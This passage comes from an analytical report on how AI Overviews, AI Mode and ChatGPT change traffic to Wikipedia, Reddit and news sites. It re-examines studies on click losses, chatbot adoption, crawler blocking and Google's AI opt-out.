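A fall of 5% looks hard to reconcile with Agarwal and Sen's finding that Overviews remove about 40% of clicks. Liu describes a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues (2026), that also found about 40% fewer clicks to websites on searches where an Overview appears. Shi and colleagues cite the paper under the title *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience*, so it seems to agree with Agarwal and Sen about satisfaction too.

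The 40% is an effect per display, while the 5% also covers searches that showed no Overview. If Overviews affect clicks only on the 42% of searches where they appear, the click rates in the April draft of Agarwal and Sen give these averages over all searches:

with Overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525

without Overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622

The fall over all searches is therefore about 16%, even though it is 38% on the searches with a summary.

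That applies to Americans using Google early in 2026. Most of English Wikipedia's readers are elsewhere, and only the US had Overviews from the start. Some readers also arrive from other search engines. If the other things that affect visits stay the same, the expected fall is

US share of readers × Google's share of search × share of searches with an Overview × effect per display

The US share is about 40%, and Google handles about 90% of searches worldwide, a market figure cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. With an effect of 38% per display, the expected fall is 13.7% (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.38) multiplied by the share of searches with an Overview. A 5% fall would have required Overviews on about 37% of the searches that could lead to Wikipedia, or 35% using the 39.8% effect that PPC Land reports from the June revision.

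The actual share in 2024 was probably below 37%. The nearest measurement in time is Pew's 18%, from March 2025. Liu cites Similarweb estimates of 15% in mid-2025 and 43% a year later. Searches that lead to an encyclopedia are more likely than average to trigger a summary, because many are informational. In Agarwal and Sen's data, summaries appeared for 53% of informational searches and 42% of all searches. Scaling Pew's figure by that ratio gives about 23%, still below 37%.

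Including other countries removes part of the shortfall. Google extended Overviews to the UK and India in August 2024 and to more than 100 countries that October, so for much of the May to December period more than 40% of English Wikipedia's readers could see them. The last column of the table uses an invented average of 55% for the share of readers who could see them over the whole period.

| Share of relevant searches with an Overview | Expected fall if 40% of readers are exposed | Expected fall if 55% are exposed |
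|---|---|---|
| 18% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 23% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| 37% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 13.7% | 18.8% |

The experiment therefore implies a fall of perhaps 2.5% to 4.5% for 2024, a little below the estimates from German and French. The difference is too small to mean much, because the prediction depends on many assumptions, including that Overviews affect visits to Wikipedia as much as visits to other sites. The true effect could be larger. Wikipedia often appears near the top of the results, where Agarwal and Sen found the biggest losses, and McMahon and colleagues found that older answer boxes cut visits to Wikipedia by almost half. The effect could also be smaller, because Overviews often cite Wikipedia, and because many of the searches in question already had a knowledge panel, so some readers who wanted only a fact had stopped clicking years before.

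The prediction also assumes that a result from desktop computers in early 2026 applies to all devices in 2024, and that people didn't search more because of Overviews. It uses Americans' share of all Wikipedia traffic as their share of visits from search, and Google's share of searches worldwide as its share of the visits that search engines send to Wikipedia.

The Japanese estimate is much harder to reconcile with the experiment. It covers May to July 2024, when only the US had Overviews. Even if an Overview had appeared on every American Google search, the expected fall would be 13.7%, less than the estimated 16.53%. If each Overview halved visits to Wikipedia, Google would still have had to show one on 92% of relevant searches. Some of the fall relative to Japanese must therefore have another cause, unless the assumptions are badly wrong. The 15% in the February version is even harder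 to reconcile, because it covers all page views, including those that don't come from search, and nearly two of its five months came before the full US launch.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan called the February estimate conservative because many English readers had not yet seen Overviews. Partial exposure does make the effect on a whole site smaller than the effect on the readers exposed. But if only 40% of readers were exposed, a 15% fall in total views would mean that views by those readers fell by more than a third.

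The 5% figure is also out of date as a measure of what Wikipedia loses. If every English reader now had access to Overviews, and Google showed them on 43% of relevant searches, the same calculation would give a fall of about 15%. This assumes that readers outside the US see Overviews as often as Americans do, and that each display has the same effect as it did in the experiment.

### Comments in Reddit communities

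Zhang and colleagues took advantage of a rule in Google's content policies that bars Overviews from citing adult Reddit communities. Reddit is divided into communities by subject, and it labels some of their content "not safe for work", which mostly means sexual material. Google still lists both ordinary and adult communities in its search results. To check that Google follows its own rule, the researchers typed 1,000 Reddit post titles into Google by hand. Overviews appeared for 285 of the 500 titles from ordinary communities and 190 of the 500 from adult ones, and none cited adult content.

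They then followed 70,683 ordinary and 34,329 adult communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They counted exposure from August 15, 2024, when Overviews spread beyond the US and so reached most of Reddit's users. The table gives average comments per community per day.

| Communities | Before August 15, 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

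The difference between the two changes is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the ordinary communities' earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, so the increase came mostly from more people joining in. Small and medium-sized communities had much larger percentage gains than the biggest ones. The discovery effect would produce this pattern if Overviews led readers to communities they had never heard of.

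Like the February Wikipedia paper, this study subtracts one group's change from the other's, and its groups also differ in size. Comparing percentage changes instead gives an increase of about 22% rather than 12%, because ordinary communities grew by 8.7% while adult ones shrank by 10.7%. Both methods give an increase, but its size depends on the method. More than a quarter of the estimated increase of 12.6 comments comes from the decline in adult communities.

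That decline suggests that Overviews may have affected the adult communities too. When Google shows an Overview for the title of a post in an adult community, the summary can still answer the question, but only from other sources. Adult communities could therefore lose readers to the summaries without being able to gain any from their links. If so, the comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of inclusion (the benefit of being citable once Overviews exist) than the effect of availability (whether readers have Overviews at all). The Wikipedia study estimates availability, because it compares readers who had Overviews with readers who mostly didn't. Reddit's 12% gain and Wikipedia's 5% loss could both be right even if the two sites responded to Overviews in the same way.

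Zhang and colleagues also measured a different outcome, the number of comments, and most people who open a page from a search never write one. Comments could rise while visits fell if a summary took away many visitors who wanted a quick fact and sent a smaller number who joined the discussion.

### Google's ranking of Reddit as a rival explanation

Google was also changing how prominently it showed Reddit in ordinary results. In February 2024 the two companies signed a licensing deal, which made Reddit more visible in search, according to Zhang and colleagues. Google's core update in March then greatly increased Reddit's search traffic. If higher rankings brought more readers to communities about cooking or personal finance than to adult ones, comments in ordinary communities would have risen even without Overviews.

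Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis as if Overviews had launched on the date of the deal, of the March update, or of Reddit's stock-market flotation later that month. Comparing the 30 days before and after each date, they found no significant difference in comments between ordinary and adult communities. This is evidence against the ranking explanation, because if higher rankings quickly led to more comments, the March update should have produced a difference, given how many visitors it brought to Reddit.

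But a month may be too short. The gain they attribute to Overviews grew until February 2025, six months after the date they chose, and an effect of better rankings might build up just as slowly. The tests also stop before May 2024. The core update described in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* came in the same month as the international launch, so month-by-month comparisons of ordinary and adult communities can't separate their effects.

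A related doubt is that comments in ordinary communities were already rising relative to those in adult ones between May and July. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the US launch in May, and find a gain of 10.1% if they count exposure from then, but a gradual improvement in Reddit's rankings would look much the same. In their Honest DiD check, the 12% gain is no longer statistically significant if unrelated divergence after August exceeded 30% of the largest divergence before it. Separate figures for visits from Overview links and from ordinary results would settle the matter, but the study has no data on visits.

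### Discussion communities and AI Mode

Zhang and colleagues also had a language model sort communities by name and description. It labelled a community factual if someone could get most of its value by reading the posts alone, and experience-based if the value lay in the interaction. Experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day, 2.3 times the 7.7 gained by factual ones. This agrees with the theory that summaries replace facts more easily than discussion. Ranking changes could explain the difference only if they favoured discussion over facts.

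The sorting rule is not fully independent of the outcome, though. It picks out communities where comments matter most, and the outcome is also measured in comments, so an influx of new readers from any source would probably add more of them there. The ratio also compares gains in the number of comments, not percentage gains. If experience-based communities had more comments to begin with, the percentage gains would be closer together.

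The theory also predicts that the gain from discussion should shrink when people can ask Google follow-up questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by extending the data to December 2025, four months after Google made AI Mode available worldwide. The gain fell from 17.2 comments a day to 4.6 in experience-based communities, and from 7.7 to 4.8 in factual ones. By November 2025, the gain for ordinary communities as a whole was no longer distinguishable from zero.

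Zhang and colleagues considered whether people clicked less because they had come to trust AI summaries more. They argue that growing trust would have reduced the gains gradually, whereas the gains held steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after the August launch. Trust should also matter most for facts, where a reliable summary removes the need to click, yet the drop was larger for discussion. The age checks that Reddit introduced in the UK in July 2025 don't explain the drop either, because they would have reduced activity in adult communities and so made the gain in ordinary ones look larger.

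The evidence that AI Mode reduced the gains still rests mainly on timing. The study doesn't measure how many people used AI Mode, and the gains didn't visibly fall before August, although Americans had been getting access since May 2025. If Google had started citing Reddit less often or ranking it lower that autumn, comments would have fallen in the same communities at the same time. People could also have been taking their questions to chatbots outside Google, which is easier to study by following the same people across services.

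## Browsing records of people who take up chatbots

A chatbot sends some readers to websites, but it can also replace searches that would have brought them other readers. A publisher can count the readers who arrive from ChatGPT in its traffic logs, but it can't count the visits it lost because people searched less. To estimate that loss, researchers have to track the same people's use of ChatGPT, search engines and other sites, starting before they took up the chatbot.

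Shi and colleagues used data from Comscore, a web-measurement company, on desktop browsing by US households. The data run from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT and opened the feature to everyone.

### Referrals from ChatGPT and from Google

| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | Query | Session |
| Number recorded | 61.7 million | 409,133 |
| Share with at least one referral | 31.1% | 5.4% |
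| Households with no referral in ten months | 9.6% | 74.4% |
| Total referral visits | 31.5 million | 168,111 |

Comparing Google queries with ChatGPT sessions favours ChatGPT, because a query is one search, while a session is a conversation that may contain many questions, each of which is another chance to click a link. A return to the same conversation after more than an hour counts as a new session. The gap between Google and ChatGPT is wider when either messages are compared with queries or sessions with sessions. For July 2025, Shi and colleagues could count single ChatGPT messages, and only 1.3% of those led to a referral. They also grouped Google queries made within an hour of each other into sessions, and between 55% and 83% of those led to a referral, depending on what kinds of site the household was visiting around the same time.

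People also use ChatGPT for many tasks that need no website. Shi and colleagues could not exclude these because the records don't include what people typed. Instead, they used the other sites a household visited within 15 minutes to roughly infer the task. Comparing sessions with similar nearby visits hardly changed the gap, but the tasks could still differ, since a programmer on the same website might ask ChatGPT to fix code and Google to find a manual. The 5.4% therefore describes ChatGPT as people used it, including answers that involved no web search. The monthly figure rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as more people got access to search.

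The totals in the last row suggest a smaller gap, with 0.41 visits per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google query. If all the ChatGPT visits came from the 5.4% of sessions with a referral, those sessions averaged between seven and eight visits each, compared with 1.6 for each Google query that produced any. A few long research sessions could raise the average, but the records probably also miss many sessions. Among the households that Comscore observed every month, only 348 opened a recorded conversation without an account in ten months, but 936 showed signs of messaging without an account in July alone. If the total includes visits from unrecorded sessions, 0.41 is too high.

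### Which sites get a larger share

Reference sites' share of referrals was 13.1 percentage points larger from ChatGPT than from Google. The share was also larger for online tools (by 8.8 points), academic sites (5.4) and sites for software developers (4.7). The share for social media, which here includes video sites such as YouTube, was 15.7 points smaller. When Shi and colleagues sorted sites by how they earn money, the share for sites supported by advertising was 27.5 points smaller from ChatGPT than from Google.

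A language model classified the sites by type of content and source of income. Its labels for type of content matched a human coder's on 79 of 100 sites, but the human gave the same label to only about half of the sites the model labelled as reference. The result for advertising is more reliable, since the labels for source of income matched on 87 of 100 sites.

Even a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals amounted to very few visits. One per cent of Google's referrals was about 315,000 visits, nearly twice the total ChatGPT sent to all sites. For most sites in this period, then, ChatGPT could have a large effect on traffic only by displacing searches.

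### Searches before and after adoption

*Adoption* here means the first of three consecutive weeks in which someone uses a chatbot. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, 2025) used this definition to study 2,041 people who took up chatbots in 2022 and 2023, when almost none of the services searched the web or gave links. They compared each group of adopters with later adopters over the same calendar weeks, and left out people who never adopted because their habits might differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,008 households that took up ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the change in weekly searches on ordinary search engines.

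| Time since adoption | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First three or four weeks | +18.4 (+56%) | +8.8 (+25%) |
| From then to week 19 | −0.3* (−1%) | −5.7 (−16%) |
| From week 20 | −7.1 (−22%) | −13.8 (−39%) |

*Not distinguishable from zero. Percentages are relative to average weekly searches before adoption, which were 32.7 in the earlier study and 35.3 in the later one. The last row ends at week 47 in the earlier study and week 30 in the later one.*

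Searches rose and then fell in both periods, and the later fall was larger. The 39% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 13% to 65%. It comes almost entirely from the 366 households that adopted before February 5, 2025, because few of the others appear in the data for long enough.

Part of the early rise comes from the definition of adoption. Someone who uses a chatbot three weeks in a row must be at the computer in all three, and Padilla and colleagues found that activity on email, shopping and news sites rose by about 23% in the same weeks. They adjust for that activity, but the adjustment may be incomplete.

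The later fall in searching is harder to attribute to other causes, but people choose when to adopt. A household might take up ChatGPT when it starts looking for a job or begins a course, then search less once that is over, with or without a chatbot. Padilla and colleagues reply that any such cause would have to leave searching unchanged for about five months and then reduce it sharply. The academic year, for example, could do that, because a student who adopted in February would reach week 20 in the summer holidays. The comparison corrects for this only if later adopters were as likely to be students. Neither study found a clear difference in trends before adoption, but this doesn't rule out a change in people's needs afterwards. Shi and colleagues therefore do not claim that adoption caused the 39% fall.

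The kinds of search that declined do suggest that chatbots replaced some searches. In the 2022–2023 data, searches containing a question word fell by about 33% and long searches by 37%, while searches for only a site's name, such as "reddit", showed no clear fall. This pattern fits substitution because a chatbot without links could answer a question about how mortgages work but couldn't take users to a website.

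The effect on visits is less clear. Padilla and colleagues found no overall change in visits from search engines, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss or a gain of half. Activity on sites outside the 500 busiest fell by 26%, though this result is only weakly significant, and the 500 busiest showed no clear change. When they drew the line at the 1,000 busiest sites instead, activity on the smaller sites fell by 44%, and the evidence was stronger. Small sites depend more on people finding them through search, so they would be the first to suffer if searches fell.

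Shi and colleagues also looked at whether web search made ChatGPT a better replacement for Google. Households that adopted ChatGPT after its web search opened to everyone cut back sooner than earlier adopters. Between weeks 4 and 19 they made 14.8 fewer searches a week, while earlier adopters showed almost no change. But only 54 of these later adopters were still being observed at week 19. If only the groups of adopters observed for the whole period are included, the difference between early and late adopters over the first 20 weeks falls from 12.8 searches to 7.5, which could be due to chance.

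### When search opened to people without accounts

Households that already used ChatGPT without an account gained its web search on February 5, 2025. They did not choose the date, which removes the problem of people adopting a tool when their needs change. Shi and colleagues compared 945 of these households with 429 that had used Gemini, Google's chatbot, but not ChatGPT, and followed both groups for 25 weeks after that date.

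ChatGPT use rose, but the estimated average change in ordinary searches was zero, plus or minus nearly four a week. Shi and colleagues then divided the households at 18.5 searches a week, the midpoint for the ChatGPT users. Searches fell by 3.7 a week, or about 36%, in households that had searched less. The estimate for households that had searched more was a rise of 2.9 a week, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but Shi and colleagues chose this division after comparing alternatives and call the analysis exploratory.

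The main estimate measures every change from a single week, the one before February 5, so an unusual week would distort every result. With all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline, searches among the lighter searchers still fall, by 2.8 or about 27%, though the size of the fall differs from the main estimate.

The drop in searches is also oddly large compared with the change in ChatGPT use. Lighter searchers had only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions a week, or about one more every nine weeks. If those extra sessions had replaced the lost searches, each would have replaced 34. The missing records for people without accounts probably explain some of this mismatch, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT without one. Sessions that would have happened anyway may also have replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look up a price or a news story. Or something else may have reduced these households' searches.

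Gemini users are a sensible comparison group because they had also taken an interest in AI. But Gemini may have replaced some of their searches too, in which case the comparison would understate ChatGPT's effect. Those who later took up ChatGPT also stayed in the comparison group, which would have the same result.

Lighter searchers had used search engines more for online tools and brands' own sites, and less for social media, than heavier searchers had. ChatGPT can do a calculation or describe a phone, but it can't replace watching a video on YouTube. Across all the households, referrals from search engines to tools fell by 46% and to brands' sites by 27%. With the 18-week baseline, both falls shrink to about 10% and neither can be distinguished from zero, so the evidence about which sites lost visits is weak.

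### Evidence that chatbot users browse more widely

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same company's records. They studied 4,394 people who took up chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. After adoption, these people visited more distinct websites each week, an increase that shrank but lasted for much of the 12-week follow-up. Their search engine use rose briefly and then declined. Gholami and colleagues suggest that chatbots complement search, perhaps by saving time that people then spend on other sites. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, a post on Augmented Returns by a researcher who worked on another study of household browsing, likewise reports that ChatGPT users spent more time online on leisure.

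Gholami and colleagues also studied individual browsing sessions in a second sample, made up of 308 Chrome users in 2025. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 sites in sessions where they used both a chatbot and a search engine, and 17.1 in sessions where they used only a search engine. Adjusting for session length and differences between people reduces the gap to about two sites. The remaining gap may reflect the task, because someone planning a holiday, for example, is likely to use both tools and open many sites.

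They also report that people visited an outside site within five minutes of 70% of chatbot queries and 64% of searches. The 70% figure can be consistent with 5.4% because it counts any outside page, however the person got there. It would include someone who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph and then returns to the website where she is writing. Shi and colleagues count a visit only if the record lists ChatGPT as the page it came from, so they miss a reader who sees a shop's name in an answer and types in its address.

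### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree much less when compared at the same number of weeks after adoption. All three found more searching at first. Gholami and colleagues stopped at week 12, but the decline that Padilla and colleagues found in the 2022–2023 data did not appear until about week 20.

The outcomes also differ. A person can search less and still visit more sites. Someone who used to open five pages on each of four sites might now open one page on each of ten, which would more than double the number of distinct sites but halve page views. Greater variety therefore does not guarantee that sources as a group receive more visits.

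Comparison groups may matter too. Gholami and colleagues say they compared adopters with people who had not yet adopted, but their 1.77 million weekly records are far too many to come from 4,394 people, so the sample must include many who did not adopt in that period. If people who take up chatbots are becoming more active online anyway, comparing them with everyone else would make chatbots look like a complement. They adjust for visits to email sites, which should remove some of this bias. They also caution that people may adopt a chatbot just when they face a complicated task, so they don't attribute the whole increase to the chatbot.

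The February comparison estimates only the effect of adding web search, because everyone in its ChatGPT group already had a chatbot. An average effect of zero is therefore compatible with a large fall after people first adopted ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had already replaced the searches it could answer from training, adding web search would displace only some of the remaining searches.

An average can also combine opposite responses, so a sample with many light searchers might show a fall and one with many heavy searchers might show no change. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap between 39% and zero, though. The households in the adoption study averaged 35 searches a week, well above the 18.5 that separated light from heavy searchers in February, and their searches still fell. A few very heavy searchers may have raised that average, however.

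### A fifth of Google's searches

If ChatGPT did cause the 39% fall, its links could hardly have made up for the lost visits. An adopting household made 13.8 fewer searches a week. At Google's rate of 31.1%, about 4.3 of those would have led to a visit. At ChatGPT's rate of 5.4% per session, the household would need 80 sessions a week to replace those visits. The searches that ChatGPT displaces may be ones that seldom led to a click, since households seem to keep searching for particular sites. If the displaced searches led to visits half as often as the average search, the household would still need 40 sessions a week.

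ChatGPT has grown much since those records end. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT's users had increased from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. Fry also claimed that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google. Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that other traffic data differ. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison with Google, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

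Even if the figure is right, Google may not have lost a fifth of its searches. People ask chatbots some questions they would never have typed into a search engine, and a follow-up question in a conversation may not replace a search.

ChatGPT may send other sites far less than a fifth as many visits as Google, even if it handles a fifth as many searches. If its searches led to referrals at 1.3%, the rate for all ChatGPT messages in July 2025, and Google's queries still did so at 31.1%, ChatGPT would send other sites less than 1% as many visits as Google. Messages that trigger a web search probably lead to more clicks than messages in general, but even at five times the 1.3% rate, the figure would be about 4%.

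## What happens when a publisher blocks or opts out of AI services

Large news sites seem to have lost about 7% of their visits in the weeks after they blocked AI crawlers, a larger loss than a publisher might expect given how few readers chatbots send. A much smaller site used a different control, opting out of Google's AI search features for four weeks, and lost about a fifth of its clicks from Google.

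### What each control stops

A *crawler* is a program that fetches web pages automatically. A site can post a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. To keep out GPTBot, which collects text to train OpenAI's models, a publisher adds a rule that names it. The rule is only a request, and it doesn't affect text that OpenAI already has.

Google's AI services are harder to block this way because the same crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews. Publishers can also list Google-Extended in robots.txt, but PPC Land explains that this is not a separate crawler. It signals how Google may use pages that Googlebot has already fetched. Search Engine Journal notes that it does not affect whether a page appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode.

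| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule for an AI company's crawler | New visits by that crawler, if it obeys | Use of text already collected; visits by other crawlers |
| robots.txt rule for Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models; use of the pages for answers in the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| *nosnippet* tag on a page | Direct use of the page's text in AI Overviews and AI Mode | An ordinary link, without its description |
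| Google's 2026 opt-out | Links to the site and use of its text in Google's AI search features | Ordinary results; AI training |
| *noindex* tag on a page | Any appearance in Google Search | Visits from elsewhere |

Before 2026, a publisher could use the nosnippet tag to keep its text out of AI Overviews without leaving Google Search, but the tag also removes the lines of text under a site's ordinary link. That could put the site at a disadvantage when rivals keep theirs, since users of the Newscron app preferred the article with the longer excerpt when several articles appeared together. A related tag, max-snippet, shortens the text instead of removing it.

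Google began testing the new opt-out in Britain on June 3, 2026, after an order from the UK's competition regulator. According to Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, site owners can apply it to a whole site or to one section, and it usually takes a day or two to take effect. Google then stops linking to the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, and stops using its pages to write answers there. It may still use the pages to improve Search in other ways, such as understanding the language of queries. A publisher who also objects to training has to block Google-Extended separately. The AI features will still show content from other sites, which, according to the help page, "may appear similar to yours".

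Google says opting out does not affect a site's ranking in the rest of Search, but a site can keep its rank and still lose clicks. AI features and ordinary search also sometimes overlap, as Google has started to put Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that a publisher that opts out may lose its place there, though Wilson-Beales notes that Google has not confirmed this.

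### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman studied the older method, robots.txt, in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. Their main sample is 30 large news sites, including CNN, the *New York Times*, the BBC and ESPN. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file to find the week the site first blocked an AI crawler.

Publishers began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, starting with OpenAI's and later adding those of Anthropic, Perplexity and others. About 75% of the 30 sites blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Fewer than 60% of the 500 largest news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of top retailers. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

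Because the sites blocked at different times, Zhao and Berman could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. For a newspaper that blocks in week 35, they estimate the effect in week 38 by taking the change in its visits since week 34 and subtracting the average change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked by week 38. A site that blocks in week 45 is in the comparison group until then and counts as a blocker afterwards. They average these estimates over the first six weeks after blocking, using only data from before May 2024 so that AI Overviews don't affect the result.

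They repeated the calculation with three sources of traffic data. SimilarWeb estimates total visits, which may include some by automated programs. Semrush tries to filter those out. Comscore's household panel records only visits by people. The table converts the results from logarithms to percentages.

| Traffic data | Estimated change | Margin of error | Estimate from synthetic method |
|---|---|---|---|
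| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% | −8.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% | −7.1% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% | −1.8% |

The fall in human visits is about as large as the others, but its margin of error includes zero. The estimate also depends on the method. The last column uses *synthetic* difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison sites whose earlier traffic moved like the blockers'. This reduces the estimated fall to under 2%, with a margin of error from an 11% loss to an 8% gain. A simpler regression estimates a 6% loss, with a margin of error that excludes zero, but such regressions can mislead when sites start blocking at different times, because they also use sites that have already blocked as a comparison.

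The losses appear only at the larger sites. Among the 500 largest news sites, the Semrush estimate is −6.7% for the top 50, −3.4% for the next 50 and +1.7% for the rest, and only the top-50 estimate comes close to statistical significance. When Zhao and Berman followed sites for longer, the estimated loss was no longer distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks.

### Why blocking might reduce visits

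Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of going to its site. They consider lost clicks on chatbot links less important, because chatbots sent publishers very little traffic before May 2024. As evidence, they note that direct visits were falling then, but visits from search were not. But that trend is for all 30 sites combined. A better test would be whether direct visits fell more at sites that had blocked chatbots.

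The timing is also a problem for this explanation. Most chatbots in 2023 answered from what they had learned in training, and a block doesn't remove anything from an existing model. Mentions of a newspaper should have declined slowly as companies released new models trained without its recent articles, so the loss should have grown over time. Instead, the estimates show a loss within six weeks and no longer show it after 20. Zhao and Berman drop sites from the data once those sites lift their blocks, so the later estimates may leave out some of the sites that lost most, but this wouldn't explain why the loss began so soon.

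The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Even in December 2025, less than 1% of publishers' page views came from chatbots. For blocking to have reduced visits by 7% two years earlier, chatbots would have had to prompt many more people to type in a newspaper's address than to click a link to it.

The missing visitors may also have been AI crawlers rather than people. If SimilarWeb counted some crawlers as visitors, blocking them would lower its figures even if no reader left. The similar estimates from Semrush and Comscore are evidence against this explanation, but they are not decisive because neither differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

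Publishers also chose when to block, and they might have done so when their traffic was already falling. Zhao and Berman found little sign of this. Blockers' traffic moved like that of the other sites for up to 24 weeks before they blocked, and a recent fall in visits didn't make a site more likely to block. Zhao and Berman also assigned false blocking dates at random, 50 times in each of three ways. In two of the three, none of the 50 assignments showed a loss as large as the one found with the real dates. The third used only sites that never blocked, and its results were too noisy to be much help.

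These checks can't rule out the effect of something else happening at the same time as the block. Of the 24 sites in the main sample that blocked, 19 changed nothing else in robots.txt in the months around the block, and the other five made only minor changes. But a publisher worried about giving its work away might also have tightened its paywall, and that change may not appear in robots.txt.

The comparison group is also small, since only six of the 30 sites never blocked. The sample mixes general newspapers with sports sites such as Fox Sports and 247Sports, whose traffic probably rises when the American football season starts in September. If sports sites tended to block late or not at all, newspapers that blocked in August would look as if they had lost readers. The 24 decisions to block were not all independent either, because at least three of the sites belong to News Corp.

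The study is therefore better evidence that blocking didn't bring readers back than that it drove them away. In the main estimates, the most favourable end of the range is a 2% gain.

### A site that left Google's AI features for 28 days

Google released its opt-out worldwide in August 2026. Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, tried it on his own site and published the results that November in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026). Before the test, links to the site appeared in Google's AI features 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of its appearances in Google Search. The number dropped to zero within an hour after he opted out. In an example search Shepard shows, the site still ranked first among the ordinary results. He opted back in after 28 days, and the AI links returned almost as quickly as they had disappeared.

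Shepard could not count clicks on the AI links directly because the reports Google had introduced in June showed only how often a site appeared in AI features (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). Shepard therefore compared the site's total clicks from Google with and without the AI links, and estimated that people had clicked on 0.9% of the AI appearances, with a range of 0.7% to 1.1%. That was more than twice the site's overall rate of about 0.4%. The AI features accounted for 10% of the site's appearances and, by that estimate, about 21% of its clicks. The range for the click rate implies a share of 16% to 26%.

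Shepard also found that people clicked the site's ordinary listings about 2.3% more often while the site was included in the AI features. The gain was largest for the pages that appeared most in AI answers. He calls this a halo effect and suggests that people trust a site more when they see it twice on the same page. Adding this effect raises the total to 23%.

The main result is probably too large to be chance, but the halo effect could be chance. Shepard's figures imply that the site received 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, of which four to nine came from AI features. Over 28 days that is a loss of at least 120 clicks, while chance would typically move a four-week total by about 25 to 35. The halo effect is only 10 to 20 clicks over the same period, which is less than the chance variation. It might also come from dividing up the lost clicks incorrectly. If people clicked AI links to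 the most visible pages more than 0.9% of the time, some of those clicks would be miscounted as extra clicks on ordinary listings.

There was also no comparison site, so a quiet month or a change in Google's rankings could have affected the result. Shepard warns against assuming that the numbers apply elsewhere, and says he had worked to get the site cited in AI answers. The site does seem unusual, since Wilson-Beales found lower click rates for AI features on most sites. Those features still brought "a noticeable minority" of clicks from Google's search pages.

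Smaller changes in a site's presence in AI answers may have no visible effect on traffic. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, describes one company's experiments with page changes. Most of the changes that affected how often pages appeared in Google's AI features made no clear difference to organic traffic. This is compatible with Shepard's result, because losing a fifth of his site's AI appearances would have reduced total clicks by about 4%, a drop that could easily go undetected in a test.

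Google added clicks from its AI features to its Search Console reports on December 1, so site owners no longer have to infer them (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Wilson-Beales points out that a site puts this traffic at risk by opting out but may not lose all of it, because some readers who can't click the AI link will use the ordinary one. A comparison of total clicks like Shepard's already allows for those readers. A site that repeated the test now could measure both AI clicks and total clicks, and learn how many of its AI clicks were visits it would have had anyway.

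### Why a loss after leaving doesn't show that AI features help sources

Shepard's test, like the study of German publishers that lost their longer excerpts, measures the effect of inclusion, because Google kept the feature running for everyone else. A site that opts out on its own can lose visits even if the feature has already reduced its visits, as in the example of two rival sites.

If a site gets 100 clicks when included in AI features, Shepard's estimate means that it gets about 77 when it opts out. Whether the features have helped or harmed the site depends on how many clicks it would get if they didn't exist. If that number is 130, the site loses 30 clicks because of the features and another 23 by opting out. If it is 90, the features bring the site 10 extra clicks. The opt-out test would give the same result in both cases. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which hid Overviews altogether,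 does estimate the number of clicks without them, but only for all sites together.

Adding up the losses of individual sites that opt out doesn't measure the benefit to sources as a group. When one site opts out, Google can link to another, which will get some of the lost clicks. Suppose ten gardening sites take turns opting out, and each loses a fifth of its clicks to the other nine. Each would find that it gets more clicks when included, but the links would only have moved readers from one gardening site to another.

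The same shift could exaggerate Zhao and Berman's estimate, because they compared sites that blocked with sites that had not. If chatbots mentioned the latter more often once their rivals had left, and this brought them more visitors, part of the 7% would be a gain for the sites that stayed.

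## Whether people and publishers produce less

In November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, programmers posted 109,120 questions on Stack Overflow, a site where they answer one another's questions in public. In September 2026 they posted 969. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) took these counts from the site's public database. Some researchers fear a similar decline at other sources. If people visit a source less, it may publish less, and AI systems then have less new material to learn from and quote.

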